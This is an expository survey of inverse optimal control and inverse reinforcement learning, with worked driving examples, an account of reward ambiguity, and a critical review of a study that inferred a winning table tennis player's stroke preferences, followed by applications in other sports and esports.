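# Inferring objectives from behaviour: inverse optimal control in explaining experts, teaching novices and studying living things

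## How an objective is inferred from behaviour

Inverse optimal control is a family of methods for inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. In the forward problem, ordinary optimal control computes the best behaviour from an objective (whatever an agent's choices maximise or minimise) and a description of how the world responds. The inverse problem is to find an objective under which the observed behaviour would be the best available, or close to it. Control engineers posed the inverse problem in the 1960s. Machine-learning researchers took it up around 2000 under the name inverse reinforcement learning, largely so that machines could learn a task by watching someone do it. Others have since used the same methods without training a machine, to describe what experts care about, to teach novices, and to study how people, animals and cells behave.

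When a driver goes home from work, the driver's position on the road network is the state, and taking a particular road at a junction is an action. The dynamics are the rule for how the state changes after an action, which may involve chance (a road may turn out to be closed). A reward function gives each state or action a number, with higher numbers being better. A cost function is a reward function with its sign changed, so lower numbers are better. Most models build the reward from features, which are measurable aspects of behaviour such as minutes on the road or number of turns, and multiply each feature by a weight that sets how much it counts. States, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next make up a Markov decision process. A policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing an action in each state. Its value function gives the total future reward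 expected from each state when the driver follows that policy. Most models also discount future rewards, multiplying them by γ, a number slightly below 1, for each step of delay.

In the forward problem, a navigation program has the map and the weights and finds the route. In the inverse problem, an observer has the map and some recorded trips, called demonstrations, and tries to infer the weights. The observer usually treats the dynamics as known and assumes that the driver knows them too. An agent that acts well on a mistaken picture of its task can be mistaken for one with different aims. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) addresses this case.

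### Two origins

The control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 when a linear control system is optimal. A linear controller applies a correction proportional to the error it measures. Engineers already knew how to compute the best such controller, called a linear quadratic regulator, for a quadratic cost, which is a weighted sum of squared errors and squared control efforts. They were less sure how to choose the weights. *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems* (Obermayer and Muckler, 1965) describes designers trying one set of weights after another until they judged the result good. Kalman took the controller as given and asked which costs, if any, it minimised. He hoped to "discover general properties shared by all optimal control laws" (quoted in Obermayer and Muckler, 1965). For linear systems with constant coefficients, a single control input and a fully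 measured state, he showed that an optimal controller must be stable and that its feedback must make the system less sensitive to variation in its parts. A course timeline from McGill University (2024) credits Boyd and colleagues with the general linear quadratic case thirty years later.

The second origin is in machine learning, where Ng and Russell (2000) posed the problem for Markov decision processes in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They gave two reasons to solve it: a machine could acquire a skill from an expert, and a scientist could find out what reward function "a natural system" is optimising. The second reason motivates the studies of movement, animals and cells.

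Their central result is a test for whether a given reward explains a given policy. Let P be the table of transition probabilities when the agent does what the expert does, P_a the table when it takes some other action a, and R the list of rewards, one per state. The value function of the expert's policy is then V = (I − γP)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal exactly when

(P − P_a)V ≥ 0 for every other action a, in every state.

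A reward R explains the expert's policy if an agent never gains by departing from the expert's choice once and then returning to it. Each possible departure gives a linear inequality in R, so the rewards that explain a policy form a region with flat sides, which a computer can search efficiently. This region is large, so Ng and Russell preferred rewards that put the widest gap between the expert's action and the next best one, and that are small and mostly zero. These tie-breakers are reasonable, but the analyst chooses them and they carry no information about the expert.

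### One example in full

Kalman's question has a version small enough to solve by hand. The driver has drifted from the centre of the lane. Call the distance from the centre e, in centimetres, and the correction at each step u, so that

next error = error + correction.

Suppose the driver in the recordings always removes the same fraction k of the error, so that u = −ke. Suppose also that the driver minimises the sum over all steps of qe² + ru², where q is the weight on error and r the weight on effort. The task is to find values of q and r that make this steering the best possible.

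Imagine changing the first correction by a tiny amount and changing the second by the same amount in the opposite direction. The car then follows its old path from the second step onwards. Only three terms of the total cost move: the effort of the first correction (ru₀²), the error after it (qe₁²) and the effort of the second correction (ru₁²). If the original steering was optimal, no such change can lower the total, whichever way it goes, so the rate of change has to be zero:

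ru₀ + qe₁ − ru₁ = 0.

The driver's rule supplies the values u₀ = −ke₀, e₁ = (1 − k)e₀ and u₁ = −k(1 − k)e₀. Putting them in and dividing by e₀ leaves q(1 − k) = rk², or

q/r = k²/(1 − k).

A driver who removes half the error each time (k = 0.5) has a ratio of 0.5, so a squared centimetre of error counts half as much as a squared centimetre of correction. At k = 0.618 the ratio is about 1, and the two count equally. At k = 0.9 it is 8.1. The ratio rises steeply when k is close to 1, so a small error in measuring k there causes a large error in the inferred priorities. An observer who measures 0.95 when the true value is 0.9 gets a ratio of 18 instead of 8.1.

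A driver with k = 1.5 overshoots the centre by half the previous error at each correction. The car still settles, but the formula gives −4.5, and no pair of positive weights makes this steering optimal. *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint*, a 2020 paper on learning controllers from examples, rules out such controllers by accepting only those for which suitable weights on state and effort exist.

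Obermayer and Muckler found negative weights when they first tried the method on people. They took published linear models of human operators using a hand control to cancel an error on a display, and computed the cost that each model would minimise. To get an answer, they had to fix the effort weight at 1, allow only squared terms, and drop the operator's reaction delay. The weights showed little consistency, and the third weight was negative in all eight models from one data set, which taken literally means that the operator preferred larger deviations. They suggested that people might minimise something other than a quadratic cost, such as absolute error, or that the fitted models had left out quantities the operators were responding to. They drew no firm conclusion because they had so few subjects.

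The overshooting driver's steering can be described as optimal if the cost may include products of error and correction. *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality* (2020) proves that, with such products allowed, any linear feedback that stabilises a linear system is optimal for some positive-definite quadratic cost. For k = 1.5, one such cost is 9e² + 10eu + 3u². It is positive whenever the error or the correction is nonzero, and overshooting by half minimises its total. But the term 10eu lowers the cost whenever the correction opposes the error, so in effect it rewards the driver for correcting hard. If the analyst may add terms like that, nearly any steering that keeps the car on the road is optimal for some cost. Calling a behaviour optimal is therefore informative only if the allowed costs are limited, and researchers who study human movement argue a good deal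 about which costs to allow.

### Matching an expert's totals

When there are many features and no simple formula for the weights, an algorithm has to search for them. One family of methods compares policies by their feature totals, which are the average discounted amounts of each feature, such as minutes or turns, that a policy accumulates. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, two policies with the same totals earn the same reward under any weights. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) builds a method on this fact. If the learner's totals are within a distance ε of the expert's, the learner's reward is at most ε below the expert's for any true weights that form a vector of length at most 1.

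The procedure starts with a list containing any single policy. Each round finds the weights under which the expert outperforms every policy on the list by the largest margin. If that margin is tiny, the procedure stops. Otherwise, it solves the forward problem for those weights, adds the resulting policy to the list, and begins another round.

Suppose a driver can take three routes home. The motorway takes 20 minutes with 2 turns, the road through town takes 15 minutes with 6 turns, and the ring road takes 40 minutes with 2 turns. The driver always takes the motorway. If the list of alternatives starts with only the town road, the motorway differs from it by 5 more minutes and 4 fewer turns, and the weights that favour the motorway by the largest margin are +0.78 per minute and −0.62 per turn. A driver with these weights would enjoy long journeys and choose the ring road, so the ring road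 is added to the list. The weights must then make the motorway beat both alternatives, and the new values are −0.16 per minute and −0.99 per turn. The motorway is the best of the three routes under these weights, so the learner's total minutes and turns equal the driver's and the procedure stops.

The learner now drives home correctly, but its weights make a turn as bad as about 6 minutes of travel time, a figure the driver never revealed. Choosing the motorway over the town road shows only that 4 turns are worse than 5 minutes, so one turn is worse than 1.25 minutes. The figure of 6 depends on how long the ring road is. Abbeel and Ng state that their guarantee covers performance and that the method need not recover the expert's reward.

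Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment supports this. One of them drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, some deliberately bad, and for each style the algorithm produced a controller that drove in a recognisably similar way. The weight on collisions was −0.077 for the style that avoided them and +0.234 for the style that sought them out, so the signs make sense. But the match was looser than the signs suggest. The collision-seeking demonstrator spent about 47% of the time in the middle lane, and the learned controller spent 32%. That may be good enough for building a car that drives in a certain style, but the weights are at best weak evidence of what the driver values. Abbeel and Ng also selected the policy for each style by inspection from the thirty or so the algorithm produced.

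### Making better paths more likely

Real drivers do not take the same road every day, and a method that insists on perfect choices has no good way to handle the exceptions. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced perfection with noisy optimality, the assumption that an agent chooses better options more often, though not always. In their model

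probability of a path = exp(weights × feature totals) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all the paths add up to 1. Two paths with equal reward are equally likely, and a path whose reward is higher by 1 is about 2.7 times as likely.

The exponential form follows from the principle of maximum entropy. Many probability distributions over paths would reproduce the driver's average feature totals, but some favour particular roads for no reason visible in the features. Ziebart and colleagues therefore choose the distribution with the greatest entropy, which is the most spread-out one that still matches the totals. When the dynamics involve no chance, this distribution has exactly the exponential form.

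To fit the weights, the algorithm starts with a guess, computes how often the model would take each road, and compares the model's average feature totals with the recorded ones. The differences give the direction in which to move the weights. For example, with the ring road closed, a driver who takes the motorway on 8 trips out of 10 and the town road on the other 2 averages 19 minutes and 2.8 turns. A first guess of −0.2 per minute and −0.3 per turn gives the motorway a probability of 55%, which makes the model's averages 17.7 minutes and 3.8 turns. The model's average is too low for minutes and too high for turns, so the next guess penalises minutes less and turns more. The algorithm keeps adjusting the weights until the averages agree.

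Ziebart and colleagues fitted the model to more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, on a network of over 300,000 road segments. They described each path by 22 features, covering road type, speed, lanes and kinds of turn, and learned one set of weights for all the drivers. They then tested the model on trips not used in the fitting. Given the start and destination, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. Assuming that drivers take the fastest route gave 72.4%, and the best competing inverse method gave 77.7%. The inferred preferences therefore capture more about drivers than a wish to arrive quickly, although that wish alone accounts for most of the predictive accuracy.

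A model can apply noise to each action or to whole paths. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) applied it to each action, making an action more likely the better the agent could do afterwards. Suppose three equally good paths lead home, and two of them share their first road. If noise applies to actions, the driver is equally likely to take either road at the first junction, so the separate path has a probability of 50% and the other two have 25% each. If noise applies to whole paths, each has a probability of one third. The same recorded trips can therefore yield different weights under the two versions, and an analyst seldom has independent evidence about which is right.

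Random dynamics require more care because a driver cannot base choices on accidents that have not happened yet. The 2008 method approximated by assuming that chance has little effect on behaviour. A later version, maximum causal entropy, lets each choice depend only on what the agent has seen so far. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called it the most popular formulation in the field at that time.

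### Searching over weights, or checking the conditions

Researchers who study movement usually work with smooth trajectories of a limb or body instead of choices at junctions, and they tend to use a nested search. *Inverse optimal control for deterministic continuous-time nonlinear systems* (Johnson, Aghasadeghi and Bretl, 2013) describes the version that Mombaur and colleagues used to model the paths people take when they walk to a goal. An outer loop sets the weights, and an inner loop solves the full forward problem for those weights to produce a predicted trajectory. The outer loop then adjusts the weights to reduce the squared distance between the predicted and recorded trajectories.

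In the lane example, suppose the recorded errors are 100, 50 and 25 centimetres. A guess of q/r = 1 predicts errors of 100, 38 and 15, which shrink too quickly, so the search moves to a lower ratio and eventually settles on 0.5. The fit is measured in centimetres, so it is easy to judge. However, each guess requires solving a complete optimal control problem, which becomes slow for a body with many joints.

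The alternative skips the inner loop. An optimal trajectory has to satisfy certain equations at every moment, so one can put the recorded trajectory into those equations and solve for the weights directly. The derivation of k²/(1 − k) worked this way. With the recorded errors of 100, 50 and 25, the corrections are −50 and −25, the condition is −50r + 50q + 25r = 0, and q/r = 0.5 follows without a search. When no weights satisfy the equations exactly, the method picks those that violate them least. Johnson and colleagues compared such a method with three nested ones on simulated systems. Their method took less computation. It came closer to the true cost when they disturbed the system slightly, and did about as well as the others under large disturbances.

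Their comparison assumed perfect recordings, but the result here is sensitive to noise. If the camera had recorded errors of 100, 52 and 24, the same arithmetic would give q/r = 0.38. Two centimetres of noise change the answer by almost a quarter because the equations depend on differences between successive corrections, and taking differences magnifies noise. Longer recordings help to average this out.

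Limits on what a body can do cause a separate difficulty. In *Constrained Inverse Optimal Control with Application to a Human Manipulation Task*, Menner, Worsnop and Zeilinger (2019) simulated a pendulum whose motor could deliver at most 5 newton-metres. Their method estimates the cost weights and the limits together, and it recovered the true weights from about half a second of motion. When they left out the limit, the weights came out wrong for every stretch of motion in which the motor had reached it, because the cost was the only part of the model that could be adjusted to fit the missing force. In the same way, an analyst studying a person could mistake the effect of a stiff shoulder for a preference.

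### Why several objectives fit the same behaviour

As the commute example showed, several different objectives can make the same behaviour optimal. This ambiguity in the inverse problem takes different forms, some more harmful than others.

The crudest objective that fits any behaviour is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal, including the observed one. A constant reward has the same effect in a task that never ends. A method that only requires the objective to fit the behaviour may return one of these, so Ng and Russell added tie-breakers and Abbeel and Ng added a margin.

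Rescaling is a less serious problem. Multiplying all the weights by 10 changes no choice, so the lane example yields only the ratio q/r, and statements about absolute weights mean nothing until the analyst fixes one of them. Under noisy optimality the scale does matter, because larger weights make choices more consistent. But the analyst then cannot tell a driver who cares a great deal from one who is merely careful, since both choose consistently.

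Different costs can also fit the same behaviour equally well when the analyst's features vary together. In the 8-out-of-10 example, the model fits whenever four times the cost of a turn exceeds five times the cost of a minute by 1.39. It therefore fits with costs of 0.35 per turn and nothing per minute, and also with 0.60 per turn and 0.20 per minute. Quadratic costs have the same problem in more dimensions. With three state variables and one control, the behaviour supplies three numbers (the feedback gains), but a full table of weights on the state has six independent entries. *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators* (2023) confirms that even perfectly optimal trajectories do not in general determine that table.

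The last kind is harder to see. Give every state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), called a potential, and add to the reward for each move the amount

γΦ(next state) − Φ(state).

The lecture notes *Inverse RL* trace this construction, known as reward shaping, to a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell. The additions cancel along any path because each move takes away what the previous one added, leaving only the potential of the starting state, which the agent cannot change.

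Suppose the driver can go straight home or stop at a shop on the way. Let γ = 0.9, and let the potentials be 4 at work, 10 at the shop and 0 at home.

| Move | First reward | Added amount | Second reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work to shop | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5 | 5 |
| Shop to home | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |
| Work to home | 5 | 0.9 × 0 − 4 = −4 | 1 |

Under the first reward, the trip via the shop is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the direct trip is worth 5. Under the second, they are worth 5 and 1. The trip via the shop is worth 4 more in both cases, but the two rewards describe different people. The first wants to get home with groceries, while the second likes arriving at the shop and gets nothing from bringing the groceries home. Since both would make the same choice, an observer could watch this driver for years without learning which reward is the right one.

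Either reward will do for a machine that only has to drive the same roads in the same way, but the ambiguity is a real problem for a psychologist who wants to say what the driver enjoys. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* defines a distance between rewards that deliberately ignores differences of this sort.

Even a complete record of the policy leaves the objective ambiguous. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) gave Ng and Russell's method the exact dynamics of a 16-by-16 grid and the optimal action in every square. The recovered reward had a similarity of 0.85 to the true one, where 1 is a perfect match and a random reward scores around 0, and it led to the same action as the true reward in 94% of the squares. Even under these ideal conditions, the good result depended on a preference for rewards that are mostly zero, which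 happened to suit the grid.

### What narrows the answer

More trips on the same roads only make the estimate of the policy more exact. Narrowing down the objective takes a different kind of observation, most naturally one made after the environment changes. Suppose roadworks add 5 minutes to the motorway, and the driver now uses it on only half the trips. An even split means that the two routes have equal cost, so four times the cost of a turn equals ten times the cost of a minute. Together with the earlier condition, this gives costs of 0.28 per minute and 0.69 per turn. For this driver, a turn is therefore equivalent to two and a half minutes of travel, and no other pair of weights fits both sets of trips.

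A different discount factor would distinguish the two shoppers, but roadworks would not, because the potentials cancel along every path on any map. If γ falls to 0.4, the driver cares much less about what comes later. Under the first reward, the shop is now worth 0.4 × 10 = 4, less than the 5 for driving straight home, so the driver skips it. Under the second reward, the driver still goes to the shop, which is worth 5, compared with 1 for driving straight home. An experimenter cannot change a person's γ directly, but can sometimes do something equivalent, such as raising the chance that a session stops before the later reward arrives.

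A general argument covers both remedies for an agent with noise in its actions. Under that form of noisy optimality, the logarithm of the probability of an action equals the reward for it, plus the discounted value of where it leads, minus the value of the present state. Turned round, this reads

reward = log probability of the action + V(state) − γ × average V(next state).

The observer can measure the probabilities but not V, and any choice of V produces a reward that fits. The ambiguity is therefore one free number per state, the same as in reward shaping, with −V as the potential. If the observer also sees the same agent, with the same reward, under a second discount factor or in a place where the same actions lead to different states, this gives a second formula for the reward, with its own unknown values. With 10 states and 4 actions, setting the two formulas equal gives 40 equations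 in 20 unknowns. If the two settings differ enough, the equations determine the rewards up to a single constant added to all of them, which no behaviour could reveal in a task without an end. If the settings are too alike, many of the equations are redundant and the ambiguity remains.

These results require action probabilities measured without error, the right model of the agent's noise, and a reward that stays the same across settings. A mouse that is thirstier on the second day violates the last condition. An analyst who cannot observe the agent in new settings can still report how uncertain the reward is. Ramachandran and Amir do this by computing a probability for every candidate reward from the agent's actions and the analyst's prior knowledge. If the actions cannot distinguish two candidates, their relative probability stays the same as it was before the actions were observed.

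## What a winning table tennis player prefers

In the driving examples, the observer had a map and so knew where each action would lead. Nobody has such a map for table tennis, because the result of a stroke depends on what the opponent does next. In *Learning Strategies in Table Tennis using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Muelling, Boularias and colleagues (2014) inferred a strong player's objective without one, by comparing his rallies with those of players who lost. They wanted to know what a good player considers when choosing where to send the ball, and planned to use the answer in a table tennis robot.

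### From rallies to features

Muelling and colleagues treated a rally as a Markov decision process with one action per stroke. The state covers what a player can see when the stroke begins: where the incoming ball bounced, its speed and direction, where both players are, how the opponent is moving, and whether the ball is a serve. The action is the return, described by its landing point, its speed and two angles at the bounce, one for the ball's direction across the table and one for how flat its path is.

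The reward is a weighted sum of features, which they chose by hand:

- the landing zone, measured as closeness to the centres of nine cells on the opponent's half
- the two bounce angles
- closeness to the end and side edges of the table
- speed, and whether the ball is a smash (faster than 10 metres per second)
- distance from the landing point to the opponent's racket hand, along the table and across it
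- closeness to the opponent's elbow
- whether the ball goes against the opponent's direction of movement
- winning the rally (+1) or losing it (−1).

The experiment left out spin, which matters a great deal in ordinary play but is hard to measure. The players used rackets whose surfaces did not allow it.

### Recorded rallies in place of a model

Without a model of the opponent, an analyst cannot solve the forward problem for each guess at the weights. Muelling and colleagues instead looked for weights under which the expert's play scored higher than the other players' recorded rallies. The weights therefore describe how the expert differed from these particular players. A goal that the expert and the others pursued equally well, such as clearing the net, would get little weight however much the expert cared about it.

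They compared three methods. The whole-game margin method applies Abbeel and Ng's procedure to each player's average feature totals over a game. But players seldom plan more than a few strokes ahead, and totals counted from the serve can hide what happened later in the rally.

The state margin method compares similar moments. For each of the expert's strokes, it finds the most similar situations in the other players' rallies and compares the features of the next one to three strokes. If D is the list of summed differences between the expert and the others, the method picks the weights w that maximise

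w · D − λ|w|²,

where λ is a constant that keeps the weights small. Setting the derivative to zero gives w = D/2λ, so each weight is proportional to how much more of that feature the expert's play contained. Nothing in this calculation checks that the expert's strokes are the best available under the weights. A feature that merely accompanies another one also gets a weight of its own.

The relative entropy method comes from Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Relative entropy measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The method starts from a baseline distribution over rallies and looks for the closest distribution whose average feature totals match the expert's, within a set tolerance. The solution has the form

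probability of a rally = baseline probability × exp(weights × feature totals) / Z,

which is the maximum entropy model with a baseline added. The tolerance acts as a charge on large weights, so a feature on which the expert hardly differs from the baseline gets a weight of zero.

Boularias and colleagues fit the weights without a model of how the ball and the opponent respond, by reweighting recorded rallies. The probability of a rally is the probability of the player's choices multiplied by the probability of those responses. The second factor is the same under the baseline as in the recordings, so it cancels when one probability is divided by the other. Muelling and colleagues let every recorded rally count equally at the start, which in effect makes the other players' play the baseline.

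Suppose the only feature is the sideways distance between the landing point and the opponent's racket, and three recorded rallies have values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 metres. At a weight of zero, each rally counts for a third, and the average is 0.5 metres. If the expert's average is 0.6 metres, the weight has to rise to about 1.1 per metre, which gives the rallies shares of 23%, 28% and 49%. If the expert's average were 1 metre, no weight would be large enough, because the method can only use the kinds of play in the recordings, and none of the recorded rallies reaches that value.

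In Boularias and colleagues' own tests, on a simulated grid of 2,500 squares, their method learned a reward close to the true one from 10 demonstrations and 10 random trajectories. A maximum entropy method that first had to learn the dynamics missed the reward for reaching the goal. They also note that their derivation does not require the expert to be optimal. That is convenient here, but it means a successful fit is not evidence that the expert was optimising anything.

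### The matches

Eight right-handed people took part. Five were naive players who had never belonged to a table tennis club. The other three had played in a club for at least eight years, and one of them was the opponent for the other seven participants. Each played him under three conditions: a cooperative game to keep the ball going for ten minutes, a game in which only the participant tried to win while the opponent returned the ball "nicely", and a game in which both tried to win. Sixteen cameras tracked the upper bodies of both players and a ball coated in reflective powder.

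One club player beat the opponent in the fully competitive game, winning 41 of 75 rallies, and Muelling and colleagues called him the expert. The other club player lost, as did all five naive players. The expert data came from the winner's competitive game, and the comparison data came from his cooperative game and the losers' games in all three conditions.

To test the weights, Muelling and colleagues fitted them seven times, each time leaving out one loser or the expert's cooperative game, along with 20 of the expert's competitive rallies. They computed the average reward per stroke in the rallies they had left out, ignoring the feature for winning and losing. The table shows how far each player's average fell below the expert's. The scale of the weights is arbitrary, so the gaps can be compared only within a column.

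| Player | Whole-game margin | State margin | Relative entropy | Points won and lost, both competing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive 1 | 1.01 | 1.16 | 0.70 | 13–33 |
| Naive 2 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 17–33 |
| Naive 3 | 0.90 | 1.24 | 0.60 | 10–33 |
| Naive 4 | 1.16 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 5–33 |
| Naive 5 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 17–33 |
| Skilled 1 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 20–33 |
| Expert, cooperating | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.55 | |

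Players with larger gaps tended to win fewer points. Across the six losers, the correlation between gap and points won is −0.84 for the whole-game margin method, −0.64 for the state margin method and −0.83 for relative entropy, though six players are too few to estimate these correlations precisely. The last row is perhaps the best evidence that the weights reflect aims, because the expert had the same ability in both games but his reward fell by about half a point when he stopped trying to win.

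### What set the expert apart

All three methods gave the largest reward to winning the rally. Among the other features, Muelling and colleagues name three key elements of the expert's play: hitting cross to the opponent's backhand, landing the ball far from the opponent, and keeping it flat. They tested each feature by comparing the expert's average reward with that of the six losers in a paired t-test. These are the p-values for the main features:

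| Expert's tendency | State margin | Relative entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Landing zones on the backhand side | 0.008 | 0.03 |
| Direction cross to the backhand | 0.018 | 0.016 |
| Sideways distance from the racket | 0.044 | 0.046 |
| Against the opponent's movement | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Away from the elbow | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Faster balls | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Flatter balls | 0.26 | 0.73 |

The results support the backhand and, more weakly, the distance from the racket as features that distinguished the expert. They don't support flatness, even though both methods gave it a large weight. Playing against the opponent's movement has better statistical support than flatness but is not among the three key elements. The paper reports 4 degrees of freedom for its tests, but the p-values match 5, the correct number for six players. It also tests ten features without correcting for the number of tests. A strict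 correction would require p-values below 0.005, and none of the results clearly meets that threshold.

Muelling and colleagues found that the expert's advantage in direction was largest two strokes before the end of a rally, while his advantage in distance from the racket was largest on the last stroke. They suggest that he planned two strokes together, pulling the opponent wide to his backhand side and then playing the next ball away from him. By their account, Naive 2 and Skilled 1 also played to the backhand but did not follow up in this way.

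This is plausible, and a coach could use it. But another of the paper's results fits it poorly. On the last stroke alone, Naive 2's total reward was 0.21 higher than the expert's, and Skilled 1's was 0.12 higher. The two results can both be true, because other features might have made up for a poor finishing shot. Still, if the finishing shot won the expert his match, his last strokes should have earned more reward than theirs.

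### Whose preferences these are

The test leaves out each loser in turn but never the expert. Most of his competitive rallies are in the fitting data every time, so the test shows that the weights can be used to distinguish new losers from this one man. We don't know whether they would work for a second expert. The evidence that he is an expert is also fairly weak, because if he and the opponent had been evenly matched, he would still have won 41 or more of the 75 rallies about one time in four.

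All the matches were against the same opponent, who may have had a weak backhand, and Muelling and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for his personal weaknesses. A preference for the backhand side could be general table tennis wisdom or something the expert noticed during the warm-up, and these matches cannot show which. The matches were also played without spin. Skilled 1 had the most years of experience and still lost, and Muelling and colleagues suggest that he chose his strokes less effectively without spin. The winner may therefore have been the player who adapted best to this unusual version of the game.

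Another problem is that the expert's data come only from a competitive game, while the comparison data include cooperative games, in which players try to keep the rally going by sending the ball towards the other person's racket. Some of the weight on distance may therefore reflect the difference between competing and cooperating. The mixture also weakens the case for the relative entropy method, which requires the opponent to respond in the same way throughout. He was told to behave differently in different games, and Muelling and colleagues think that even in the competitive games he took more risks against players he was sure of beating.

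The methods gave some features weights of opposite sign. The state margin method gave a small positive weight to landing the ball near the edges, and relative entropy gave a negative one. The signs also differed for distance from the opponent along the length of the table. None of these features separated the expert from the losers significantly, so the differences have little effect on the main findings, but they show that weights are ambiguous when features vary together. A ball wide to the backhand is in a backhand zone, near a side edge and often far from the racket, and the recordings offer little basis for deciding how much weight each of these features should get.

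### The novice who scored like the expert

Naive 2 had no club training, yet all three methods placed this player closer to the expert than they placed Skilled 1. Muelling and colleagues suggest that Naive 2 may have chosen strokes as the expert did but executed them badly, putting many balls into the net or off the table. They also suggest that the features may not capture what made the expert better. They lean towards the first explanation because Naive 2 did well for a novice in both competitive conditions.

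The model cannot show which of the two readings is right because it assumes that the ball landed where the player meant it to. A ball that goes into the net never lands on the far side, so its placement features cannot be measured, and the comparison leaves out lost points. A player could therefore make many errors and still get a high average reward. Counting each player's errors would help, but the paper reports only scores. Naive 5 also complicates the first reading, because this player won 17 points in the competitive game, as Naive 2 did, but had a much larger gap. The features also varied a great deal within each game, so Naive 2's small gap could be partly luck.

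Differences in accuracy can also make two players with the same objective look different. Suppose a player aims 20 centimetres inside the sideline. About 2% of shots go wide if they scatter with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, and about 25% if the standard deviation is 30 centimetres. The less accurate player should therefore aim nearer the middle, and an observer who ignores accuracy would conclude that this player cares less about the corners.

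Nieves-Rivera and Archibald (2024), in *Approximate Estimation of High-dimension Execution Skill for Dynamic Agents in Continuous Domains*, build this into their model. They assume that a player aims for the best target given their own scatter, but chooses imperfectly, and that the shot then lands some random distance from the target. Their method estimates both the scatter and the quality of the choices from the landing points alone. It worked well on simulated darts, where they knew the true values. Its accuracy on real baseball pitchers was harder to judge because nobody knows the true values. For Jacob deGrom, one of the most accurate pitchers, it implied that 98% of fastballs aimed at the centre of the strike zone would land inside it, while an earlier method implied 54%. The method also needs to be given the reward in advance, which is easy for a dartboard, but here the reward is what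 we want to infer.

*Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations* (Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić, 2020) infers a person's reward and skill together, defining skill as how consistently the person chooses actions that suit their own objective. In its simulations, assuming the wrong skill level made the inferred preferences about 100 times worse, measured by the value lost in acting on them. The method has no separate term for inaccurate strokes, so a player who aimed well and missed would look like one who chose badly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) also allows for demonstrators of different quality. To settle the case of Naive 2, a method would have to estimate the objective, the quality of the choices and the accuracy of the strokes together. Landing points alone are probably not enough for this, since a ball in the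 middle of the table may be a cautious choice or a missed corner.

Choice of target is easier to separate from execution in robots. In *From Hitter to Player*, Dong, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave two simulated humanoid robots identical strokes and varied only how they chose their targets. A strategy learned through self-play won 89% of points against one that always aimed at the centre. Choice of target can therefore decide matches when execution is equal. If Naive 2 really chose like the expert, he or she must have lost a great many points through poor execution.

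### Other sports, and whether anyone has used the results

Research on team sports has far more data. Luo, Schulte and Poupart (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Team Sports*, used 4.5 million events from one National Hockey League season. They could estimate the dynamics by counting how often one situation followed another, and they modelled each team in turn, treating its opponent as part of the environment. The maximum entropy method alone failed to learn that goals matter, because goals are so rare, so they had to add a reward for goals from their own knowledge of the game. In most applications the analyst could not make this correction, because they would not already know the most important part of the answer.

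In *Valuing Sports Actions and Players with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Luo and Schulte used the combined reward to value actions and rank players. Their top 50 includes 32 defensive players, while earlier rankings based on goals included at most one, and they see no obvious bias in the new ranking. But teams usually have two defenders among their five skaters, so a proportional share would be about 20, and the new ranking may be biased towards defenders.

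In *Inferring the strategy of offensive and defensive play in soccer*, Rahimian and Toka (2022) found that the choices top teams in German football made between attack and defence depended most on features known before the match, while the bottom teams' choices depended more on events during it. They interpret this as top teams planning for the long term and bottom teams for the short term. Another possible explanation is that weaker teams fall behind more often and have to react.

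Differences in style are another problem. *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation* (Chen, Paleja and colleagues, 2020) addresses it by splitting each person's reward into a shared part for the task and a personal part for the style. Ten people guided a robot arm through three kinds of table tennis stroke, and the robot learned all three. The method assumes that everyone performs the task nearly optimally, so it suits a group of experts better than a group like Muelling and colleagues' participants.

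*ShuttleEnv* (2026) is a badminton simulator built from matches between Lin Dan and Lee Chong Wei. With such a model, an analyst could solve the forward problem and check whether an inferred reward leads to the expert's play, at least for those two players. Analysts would still need to study people, because a strategy that wins in a simulator can differ from how professionals play. The agent in *Learning Tennis Strategy Through Curriculum-Based Dueling Double Deep Q-Networks* (2025) won most of its simulated matches, but defensive lobs made up over 60% of its shots in one category, compared with 5–15% for professionals.

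There seems to be no published report of a coach or player acting on inferred weights like these. The nearest case is in esports. In *Scouting By Reward*, Yan, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate reward for each of five Counter-Strike professionals, so that a club could search for newcomers who play like its star. Given 50 anonymous clips, their system identified the right professional 84% of the time, compared with 57% for four analysts from the club FNATIC. Weapon decorations that they could not fully remove may have revealed who some of the players were. The reward also measures only how closely a move resembles the star's play, based on a classifier's confidence that the star made it, and does not show what the star was trying to do. FNATIC's coaches rated clips for the study, but Yan and colleagues do not report that the club has recruited anyone this way.

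Muelling and colleagues did not test whether players win more points when they adopt the expert's preferences, which a table tennis coach would need to know. The robot matches give some reason for caution about turning a preference into a rule. One of Dong and colleagues' simulated players always aimed away from its opponent, and it lost 73% of the points to a player using the learned strategy, which also took account of where the previous ball had gone.

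## What doctors weigh when they choose a treatment or a test

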